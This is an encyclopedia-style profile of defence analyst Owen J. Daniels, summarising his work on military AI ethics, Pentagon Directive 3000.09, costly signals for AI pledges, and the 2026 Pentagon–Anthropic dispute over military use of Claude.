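# Owen J. Daniels on responsible military AI and AI governance

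## Daniels's career and the policy background

Owen J. Daniels is a defence and technology policy analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. He writes about how armed forces should adopt artificial intelligence, how states can make credible promises about it, and how the United States should regulate it in civilian life. He wrote much of this work with colleagues.

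Military and civilian AI often have separate specialists, but Daniels came to both through his employers. He studied the ethics of military AI at an institute that works for the Pentagon, then joined CSET, which examines the security effects of new technology in general. The two subjects also overlap because the technology is often shared. A company may draft letters with the same language model that a military staff uses to sort targets, so a rule about one use is likely to affect the other.

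### Career

Daniels studied international relations at Princeton University. He worked as a defence researcher at *Aviation Week*, an aerospace trade magazine, and then as an associate director in the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council still lists him as a nonresident senior fellow.

By May 2021, Daniels was a research associate at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research body, according to *Owen Daniels*, an author page of that date from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany. He worked in IDA's Joint Advanced Warfighting Division, which studies how the separate armed services might fight together. His work covered the ethics of AI and autonomy, norms for autonomous weapons, and concepts for joint operations. IDA's web page *Joint Advanced Warfighting Division* lists two related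 projects: a study of the legal, moral and ethical aspects of an urban reconnaissance programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and a machine-learning strategy for the Marine Corps. IDA does not name the staff on either project, but both are close to the subjects of Daniels's later publications.

In 2022 Daniels was a policy communications specialist at CSET, a job that, judging by its title, involved presenting research more than producing it. He moved into research after his essay "The 'AI RMA': The Revolution Has Not Arrived (Yet)" won the grand prize in the first paper competition held by the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, which honours a long-serving Pentagon strategist. RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs", a change in technology and organisation deep enough to alter how wars are fought. The foundation then made him its second Marshall Fellow, in residence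 at CSET from 2022 to 2024. Fellows choose their own subject, and according to CSET's announcement, Daniels planned to study American technology strategy, with attention to allies and their dealings with US competitors.

By 2025 Daniels was associate director of analysis and still a fellow. CSET's staff list, *Our Team*, still included both titles in July 2026. According to his CSET biography, *Owen Daniels*, as associate director he leads the organisation's work on AI governance and supports the wider analysis team, whose director is Cara LaPointe.

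### CSET and IDA

His last two employers differ in how closely they are tied to the government. IDA dates from 1956 and runs three federally funded research and development centers. Hunter, in *Institute for Defense Analyses*, describes such centers as independent bodies that the government sponsors to meet long-term technical needs that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The model dates from the years after the Second World War, when officials wanted to keep the scientists whose help had proved valuable. IDA's largest center works mainly for the office of the Secretary of Defense, whom the present administration calls the Secretary of War. The National Science Foundation sponsors another, which advises the White House on science policy, and the National Security Agency sponsors the third, which works on codes and computing. IDA says its sponsors get an outsider's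 view with an insider's access to information. However, the sponsor often chooses the research question, and the findings may never become public.

CSET relies on donations. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave $55 million to launch it in January 2019 and later added $42 million, according to CSET. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists no other donor in its top band, which begins at $10 million. Google's charitable arm, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. Microsoft, Apple, the data company Scale AI and the defence contractor Leidos each gave less than $200,000, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

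Some of these companies sell AI to the Pentagon, and some would have to obey the civilian rules that Daniels writes about. Their gifts are much smaller than Open Philanthropy's, though, so if funding influences CSET's agenda, the influence more likely comes from that foundation. CSET requires its staff to declare outside interests and reviews the declarations twice a year, but it keeps the register internal, so outsiders cannot check it. CSET also states that it is nonpartisan and does not lobby or advocate policies, though its researchers may assess which actions would serve security. The difference between such assessments and advocacy is slight. For example, "Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI", the title of an August 2024 article by Jack Corrigan and Daniels, is clearly advice.

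CSET's papers can affect what a government does partly because CSET takes some of its research questions from policymakers, who then have a reason to read the results. After publication, its staff brief officials and congressional aides, testify at hearings, talk to reporters and hold public events. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a study that went through most of these stages, an examination of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military to see which firms were winning them. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the findings as an exclusive, the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote at a conference on the subject, and the study then, by CSET's account, informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China.

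"Informed" is a modest claim, and it comes from the party with the most interest in making it. Such influence is hard to prove because officials hear the same advice from many sources. In July 2025, Daniels told the BBC that parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan looked promising and matched earlier CSET recommendations to the government. Officials may have taken CSET's advice, or they may have reached the same view on their own. Daniels added that the major challenge would be carrying out the plan.

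### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Two events of 2026 illustrate the difference between a weapon that acts on its own and a system that only advises a commander. On 6 July, Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that AI software steered the drones to their targets and that their operators had no control over them in flight. The drones had been trained to look for fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing three. People had decided in advance what kind of object to hit, but the software chose the particular object and carried out the attack, and nobody could call it off. The drones therefore fit the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon system that, once activated, can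 select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The American military used AI in another way during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise targets. It used Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The military maintained that humans made the final decisions. Software in this role is called a decision-support system, which sifts data and offers recommendations but leaves the decision to shoot to a person.

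The line is clear in principle, but in practice it depends on how much the person actually decides. An officer with a long queue of recommendations, a few seconds for each and no separate means of checking them may approve them all without exercising any judgment. Some analysts therefore want to redraw the line. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, includes a proposal to treat the software-run "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

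### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and a revision took effect on 25 January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to assign responsibility for developing and using such weapons and to make failures rarer and less harmful. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a system under realistic conditions, and whoever uses it must follow the law of war.

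An autonomous weapon must also pass a review that ordinary weapons do not need. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development starts and again before the forces receive it. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive* describes exemptions, including one for operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary may also waive the review for urgent military need.

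The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, adding a set of ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense reported that it added no major new limits on development. Its main purpose was to clear up a misunderstanding. According to an article in Lawfare, some leaders inside the department had read the 2012 text as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems of any sort.

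Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not require a human to approve each shot. What it requires depends on the word "appropriate", which the department leaves undefined, so that the right amount of human judgment can vary with the weapon and the setting. Supporters can call this flexibility, since a missile-defence gun and a loitering drone need different kinds of control. But it also leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for judging whether the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

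The public does not know how many weapons have entered the review or whether any has failed it. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed review. After the revision, a senior official said that the process had started but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

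The directive also covers only weapons, and its definitions exclude programs that only recommend targets. Much of the American military's current use of AI, including Central Command's use of Claude, therefore falls largely outside the best-known policy on the subject. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

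On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A dispute over the directive's definitions had preceded the memorandum. The Pentagon had begun to demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Congressional Democrats feared that the rewrite would weaken human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended updating the existing terms. Daniels did nearly all his published work on military AI under the 2012 and 2023 versions of the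 directive.

### Norms, treaties and nuclear command

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense, whose leaders can rewrite it without other states' approval. Restraining several states at once requires a treaty or a norm. A treaty is a written agreement that binds consenting states under international law. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may or may not be backed by law. A state that violates an unwritten norm risks its reputation and perhaps retaliation in kind.

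A norm can last a long time without a treaty. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, yet no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that prohibits their use. A norm can also become law when states come to follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to. On military AI, the United States has preferred non-binding commitments to a treaty. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023, is a non-binding text that other governments may endorse. Such a text is quicker to agree than a treaty but easier to abandon, which is why Daniels and his co-authors came to write about the credibility of pledges.

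The pledge with the highest stakes concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns, directs and controls its nuclear forces. NC3 includes the satellites and radars that watch for missile launches, command posts on the ground and in the air, the links to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and the procedures crews use to check that an order is genuine. AI could be used in any of these, and a promise that a human will always make the decision to fire doesn't cover most of them. For example, a program that sorts radar signals cannot launch anything, but a false alarm from it could reach a president who has minutes to decide.

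### Main publications

Daniels's early writing dealt with ethics and command. "Day Zero Ethics for Military AI" (2020), written with Brian Williams, argued for bringing ethics into military AI from the start. "Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI" (2021) examined whether a popular model of combat decisions, "observe, orient, decide, act", helps or hinders thinking about AI. The 2022 prize essay disputed the claim that AI had already transformed warfare. Daniels then moved to signalling between states in "Decoding Intentions" (October 2023), written with Andrew Imbrie and Helen Toner, and to civilian regulation in "Enabling Principles for AI Governance" (July 2024), written with Dewey Murdick.

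Daniels then turned to competition with China. "China's Overlooked AI Strategy", written with Hanna Dohmen and published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025, examined China's release of advanced open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. In March 2026 RAND, another policy research organisation, published his *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, which treats national security as only one dimension of a contest for influence over AI worldwide. His book, *AI and the Future of War*, returns to the military uses of AI. Agenda Bookshop lists its publication date as 27 November 2026.

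## Ethics and adoption of AI in the US military

### Ethics before a system exists

In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, published ethical principles for military AI. The European Commission also published ethical principles that year in its guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the French armed forces did so in a white paper. Engineers can do little with such principles because it is hard to turn "reliability" or "equitability" into a specification, and even harder to judge near the end of a project whether a particular machine has either quality.

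In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020), Daniels and Williams, who were colleagues at IDA, proposed considering law and ethics much sooner. They were answering a call for ideas from the heads of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on the subject. They concede a chicken-and-egg problem: analysts know roughly what could go wrong with military AI, but the technology is often not developed enough to present a definite problem to solve. They therefore want developers to address law and ethics "early and often", beginning long before Acquisition Milestone A, when officials decide whether a programme may move from comparing options to maturing its technology. Until then, the design is mostly on paper and cheap to change.

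The work starts with the requirements, which are usually technical, such as how well a vehicle must steer itself or recognise images. Daniels and Williams would add the laws of war and relevant court rulings on liability, and bring in lawyers and ethicists to explain what those imply for the design.

Daniels and Williams next propose a paper trail devoted to legal, moral and ethical risk. They model it on the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions that DARPA officials put to anyone proposing a programme, including what they are trying to do, in plain words, and what the risks are. Developers would write down what the system does, which technologies it depends on, where it might fail and what nobody has yet researched. Daniels and Williams call this "explainability", by which they mean that an officer or lawyer without technical training can find out what the system is for and how it may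 go wrong, not that anyone can explain why a neural network produced a given output. Consistent naming also helps, since subcontractors may use different names for the same component and confuse an assessor.

To write such a document, developers must know how soldiers will use the system, which they normally consider later. Daniels and Williams therefore recommend that developers walk through a mission in detail and map the process. The developers mark each point where the machine makes a decision, each point where control passes between human and machine, and any feature of the display that might bias the operator. They then build and test a prototype and revisit the legal and ethical questions, because design changes can alter the answers.

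Daniels and Williams had been trying early ethical review on a DARPA programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy. The system was meant to move ahead of a patrol and pick out possible threats to soldiers and civilians. Directive 3000.09 did not require a review because the system was not a weapon, but a team of philosophers, lawyers, military experts and analysts examined its components from the outset.

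Their clearest example is an encounter with a stranger in the street. International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that cannot determine a person's status must therefore ask a human operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm, and its designers must leave time for the answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the operator needs 20 seconds, and the patrol and the stranger are walking towards each other at 1.5 metres a second each. They will be 60 metres closer when the answer arrives. The machine must therefore detect the stranger from well beyond 60 metres, which affects the choice of camera and radio link and how far ahead of the patrol the machine travels. An engineer who learns of the legal rule only after choosing the camera may be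 unable to fix the problem in software.

Early review can also reveal gaps in research and data. Daniels and Williams point out that there was little research on how reliably AI recognises certain kinds of human behaviour, which is important for a machine that looks for threats in a crowd. Suitable training data for a particular battlefield often did not exist either, and developers had to rely on veterans' recollections. If reviewers find such a gap early, the Pentagon can pay for research that later systems will also need.

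All this takes money and time. Daniels and Williams accept that developers may need new staff and new documents, and that the people who develop, buy and operate the equipment may have to rethink their standard procedures. They reply that an ethical problem discovered late can prevent a system from being deployed, and that early records make later reviews, such as the one under Directive 3000.09, easier to pass. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the costs and no example of a programme stopped by late objections. They were also arguing for ethics teams as members of one, with funding from DARPA, whose programme they were assessing. More seriously, they do not say who could halt a project if its developers had carefully documented a grave risk and wanted to carry on regardless.

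### Has AI revolutionised warfare?

After he left IDA, Daniels turned to how much AI was changing war. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) sets a demanding standard for such a revolution, which must make earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The idea of a revolution in military affairs goes back to Soviet theorists of the 1980s, who feared that American "reconnaissance-strike" systems, which joined long-range sensors to precision weapons, would cancel the Soviet advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, developed the idea into a general tool for studying new technology.

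Daniels assessed American and Chinese AI against each of the tool's four parts. He found that technological change was fast but uneven, as systems failed outside their training conditions and an enemy could trick them. The evolution of military systems, meaning the building of the technology into equipment, was broad but shallow. He saw almost no operational innovation or organisational adaptation. The German army of the Second World War had done both when it built its operations around fast tanks, then separated the tank units from soldiers on foot so that the tanks could use their speed. Neither the United States nor China had similarly reorganised its forces because of AI. In his prize essay, *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels had concluded that AI was more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start another.

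Most of his advice on what the Pentagon should change comes from the history of the aircraft carrier. Before the Second World War, both the American and Japanese navies had advanced carriers and aircraft, but the Americans worked out better ways to fight with them. Daniels (2023) gives several reasons in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*. The US Navy had a specific opponent in mind, Japan, as early as 1905. It tested ideas in wargames and then in large exercises at sea, and analysed the results rigorously. This led it to use the carrier for attack instead of as an escort for battleships. Admiral William Moffett, the chief promoter of naval aviation, made sure aviators could rise to command fleets. The Americans were also lucky, for example at Midway.

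Daniels wants the Pentagon to experiment in the same spirit, using a realistic picture of China and without assuming that the AI will work consistently. He also wants senior officers to understand the technology well enough to act on the findings. But he notes that the comparison with carriers has limits. Carriers belonged to one service, while AI could be useful to all of them, and he expects any near-term revolution to be limited to narrower areas such as cyber operations or surveillance. The Pentagon's central AI office works at the policy level, although the separate services will create most of the military applications. Private companies, rather than the military, lead the research, and defence purchasing struggles to keep up with them.

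Daniels would stop using speed as the main measure of success. That emphasis usually comes from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots in single combat, where the pilot who completes the loop faster wins. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) doubts that the model holds for a whole military, where many people run many loops at different speeds and an error in one spreads to others. A fast decision can still be bad or badly timed. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame at RAND in which the speed of machine decisions made a crisis escalate faster, and machines struggled to respond to signals meant to calm it. He thought logistics, maintenance and personnel were better places to start using AI, because the data there are better and no enemy is trying to corrupt them. He returned to the loop in a 2024 article for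 *Luftled*, the Norwegian air power journal, whose title is given in CSET's *Stuck between Real and Ideal* (2024).

The technical half of Daniels's argument is now dated. In 2022 he judged most military AI too immature to change operations, but by 2026 American forces were using a general-purpose language model to rank targets in a war. He had also suggested watching for learning methods that needed less computing power, but much of the progress since then has come from using far more of it.

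The half about organisations has held up better, since in one reported case the technology was available but the office had not changed to suit it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, the official could not build agents or use the model inside an inbox.

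Daniels keeps to his view in *AI and the Future of War*, a 256-page book from Polity Press that shops were selling on advance order before its late November publication date. According to the publisher's description on the Norwegian book site Bibliotekenes, he argues that AI is helping militaries achieve uses that people foresaw long ago, and that the absence of a revolution is not necessarily a bad thing. But by his own account the aircraft carrier took about two decades to displace the battleship, and an observer applying his four tests a few years into that period would also have found no revolution. It is safe to say the same of almost any technology at this stage. His practical advice still holds, though, since a military would have to experiment honestly whether it wanted a revolution or only better logistics.

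### The Iran campaign

In the war with Iran, the US military used AI in the setting Daniels had thought least suitable for it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Cooper said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name Maven or Claude.

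A staff that uses such tools to find a missile launcher in seconds may hit it before it fires or moves. Commanders could also use the time saved on sifting for more checking. Cooper, however, presented the benefit as speed, saying that leaders could make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", wording that closely matches Boyd's description of his loop.

Critics doubt that the human decision is meaningful at that pace. In Coast FM's *AI could be giving US lethal edge in Iran war*, Professor Leslie warns of "rubber stamping", and Dr Jones adds that AI is very persuasive to decision-makers. Both describe a risk without showing that it happened in Iran, and evidence is scarce. The worst known case is the bombing of a school. The United States said that it was investigating, the *Washington Post* reported that the school had been on an American target list, and Senate Democrats asked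 whether AI had helped to select it. When Chatham House wrote in March, nobody had confirmed whether it had. Investigators would at least know where to look if they had a map of where control passed between software and staff, such as Daniels and Williams wanted.

Daniels discussed the campaign on Fox News on 22 March, in an interview about how AI supports American operations, according to CSET's *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026). A month earlier he had given the Associated Press a fairly calm view of the risks. In a version of the story that WFTV ran, he said that AI carried higher stakes on the battlefield than in the back office, but that military users knew this and had been "thinking about mitigation for almost a decade".

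### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude while American forces were using it against Iran. In the summer of 2025, the department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic was the first of the four to win approval for classified networks. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

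On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. According to Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (2026), officials warned that if he refused, they could cancel the contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to gain more say over its products. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

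Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Amodei no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. An officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Voters can also remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither has much control over a software company's terms of use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had erred in relying on one model because the lead in AI changes from month to month.

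In a statement quoted by Built In, Anthropic said it prohibited the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because today's models were not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It said it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans because such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, wrote on social media that the law was failing to keep up with the technology. Much of the restraint on autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

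Daniels's published remarks concern the balance of power more than the merits of the dispute. He told Klepper and colleagues that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses, "so the company's bargaining power here is limited", and that Anthropic risked losing influence over how the department adopted AI. He told CNN that a large near-term consequence was a loss of value and trust among customers, according to Atlantic Council's *Daniels quoted in CNN article on the Anthropic safety saga* (2026). Two days later, he said on NewsNation that Anthropic's stand could set a precedent for other AI companies and that this possibility worried the Pentagon, as summarised in Atlantic Council's *Daniels featured on NewsNation panel on the Pentagon's use of AI* (2026).

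He was right about the bargaining power. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, as CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026) records. Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and Maven had moved months before. The department evidently could manage without Claude, though Michael had good reason to make the change sound painless.

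Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and two courts heard the case because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the measure "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the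 statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Both rulings stood after that, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under the law that the Washington court had considered. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court likely to grant it, given its record of reversing panels that had sided with the executive. If the ruling survives, it may set the opposite of the precedent Daniels spoke of, by showing companies that refusing the Pentagon can lead to exclusion.

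### Reviewing a model already in use

Daniels and Williams designed their review for systems that the Pentagon commissions for a known purpose. Claude had no Milestone A, because a private company trained it for the general public and the armed forces found uses for it afterwards. No lawyer could have reviewed the mission with the developers, because they were not building Claude for a particular one.

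Much of the method could still apply to the system around the model. Maven has a purpose, a display and a set of users. Its developers can map where a recommendation becomes an order, decide how the display shows uncertainty, and give officers enough time to check a target against other evidence. The same questions arose with the reconnaissance machine and the stranger, and they depend little on which company supplied the model.

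Testing is harder to carry over because the model keeps changing. Maven's users now have ChatGPT or Grok instead of Claude, and what reviewers learn about Claude's errors may not apply to either. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release and creates a board that may waive testing rules not set by statute. A month leaves little time for the repeated trials and reviews that Daniels and Williams described, and a waiver could allow the Pentagon to skip them. Congress has pushed somewhat the other way. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees, in their drafts of the 2026 defence bill, called for teams to oversee and assess the models in use.

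Better tests could have partly narrowed the dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic said it objected because current models are not reliable enough, and engineers can measure reliability for a given task, though someone must still decide how many errors are too many. But Anthropic would find mass surveillance more objectionable if a model could monitor millions of Americans without mistakes. Only Congress, the courts or a contract can settle whether the Pentagon may use a model that way.

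## Making pledges on military and nuclear AI believable

Nobody can hold a sovereign state to a rule the way Congress or a court can sometimes hold the Pentagon to one. Other governments must decide for themselves whether to believe a state's promise to use military AI carefully, and they have good reasons to doubt it. From outside, a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks much like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. A government that intends to cheat also has as much reason to make the promise as an honest one. Companies complicate matters further because they lead much of the innovation and may want different things from their home governments.

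In *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Daniels and Helen Toner recommend costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it did not follow through. They recommend them because, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* puts it, "talk is cheap, but inadvertent escalation is costly to all sides".

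### Four kinds of costly signal

The study describes four kinds of signal, which differ in when the sender bears the burden and whether its later conduct changes that burden. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces this scheme to a 2021 paper by the political scientist Kai Quek, who built on earlier work by James Fearon.

A state ties its hands when it makes a commitment that carries a later penalty if broken. It usually does this through a public promise, and a leader who breaks one risks anger at home and distrust abroad. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggest that states tie their hands on AI through unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models.

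The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does afterwards. The study's examples are large investments in testing facilities, and licensing and registration requirements for algorithms. The sender bears installment costs in the future, also regardless of its conduct. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an ally's country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. The AI equivalents of upkeep are tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres, and continuing verification of AI systems.

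The sender also pays reducible costs up front, but can recover some of the money depending on what it does next. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are worth the money only if war comes, so building them suggests a readiness to fight. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the idea to investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, and to work on standards and alternative designs. A military that paid for interpretable models would presumably recover some of the money by having fewer accidents.

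The study's general definition, a penalty for not following through, fits tied hands and reducible costs better than sunk and installment costs. An honest state also bears sunk and installment costs, so they help distinguish it from a dishonest state only if the dishonest state would find them too high. Some of the examples are also hard to classify. A licensing requirement, for instance, costs companies more than it costs the government that imposes it, and the next government can repeal it.

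### The three case studies

The first case study examines how major powers signal about military AI and autonomous weapons. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner think signalling is harder now than in the Cold War, when Washington benefited from a direct line to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Many more people and organisations now send messages, some without meaning to, and officials may misread a demonstration of AI because they lack the background to judge what it can do. A commitment is more credible when a government and its companies send compatible messages.

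They therefore advise governments to consider whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channel. Openness can conflict with security. In a hypothetical case, a navy could reassure a rival by publishing test results for its uncrewed ships, but the rival might use them to learn how to fool the ships. The study also recommends including signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors, so that each side can learn before a crisis how the other would interpret a message.

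The second case study concerns "democratic AI", the American effort to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into AI. This signal can carry more political risk than Washington intended, because it may alienate partners who do not share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy.

The third case study compares companies. Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a costly signal of restraint, and contrasted it with the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reprimanded Toner because he thought the paper dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended it as academic work, and senior figures at OpenAI discussed removing her. The board dismissed Altman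 on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. The paper was only one of several things they had quarrelled over. By the study's reasoning, Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its limits on military use, which cost it Pentagon business, was also a costly signal.

### How large must the price be?

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the CSET study, can show when a pledge is informative. Suppose a state gains 3 if others believe its pledge not to use some risky form of military AI. Using that AI anyway is worth 1 to a cautious state and 5 to a reckless one, and others cannot tell which kind it is.

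| | Does not sign | Signs and keeps the pledge | Signs and breaks it, at a cost of 2 | Signs and breaks it, at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious state | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reckless state | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

If a state loses 2 by breaking the pledge, the reckless state does best by signing and cheating (3 + 5 − 2 = 6, against 5 for not signing). The cautious state signs too, so other states can't tell the two apart by their signatures and will eventually stop believing them. If a state loses 4 by breaking the pledge, signing and cheating yields only 4, so the reckless state doesn't sign. The cautious state still does, so other states can now tell which is which.

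The penalty for breaking the pledge must therefore exceed 3, the value of being believed. The reckless state's gain of 5 does not affect this threshold, because the state can get that gain without signing.

Detection matters as much as the penalty. If the penalty for a breach is 4 but others discover only half of all breaches, the reckless state expects to lose 2 and once again chooses to sign. A sunk cost, such as an entry fee, can't separate the two states by itself either. With no penalty for cheating, signing is worth 3 to both states, so both will pay any fee below 3. But a fee of 1.5 combined with a penalty of 2 does separate them, though neither would be enough alone. The reckless state would get 4.5 by signing and cheating, less than the 5 it gets by staying out, while the cautious state gets 1.5 by signing and only 1 by staying out.

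### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration in The Hague, at the first Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The executive summary of *Decoding Intentions* does not mention the declaration, so the assessment below should not be credited to Daniels and his co-authors. In their terms, though, a public policy statement like this is an attempt to tie hands.

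The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* names Michael Horowitz, the official who also presented the revised Directive 3000.09, as the Declaration's author. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) instead credits many officials and allies. Steene was involved in developing the Declaration.

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. Among other things, states should ensure their use of AI complies with international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, give each system a well-defined use, and test it throughout its life. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended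 ways. Endorsing states commit to carrying out these measures, releasing "appropriate information" about how they do so, and continuing discussions with one another.

The Declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems, intelligence processing and payroll, so the Declaration clearly covers a system such as Maven.

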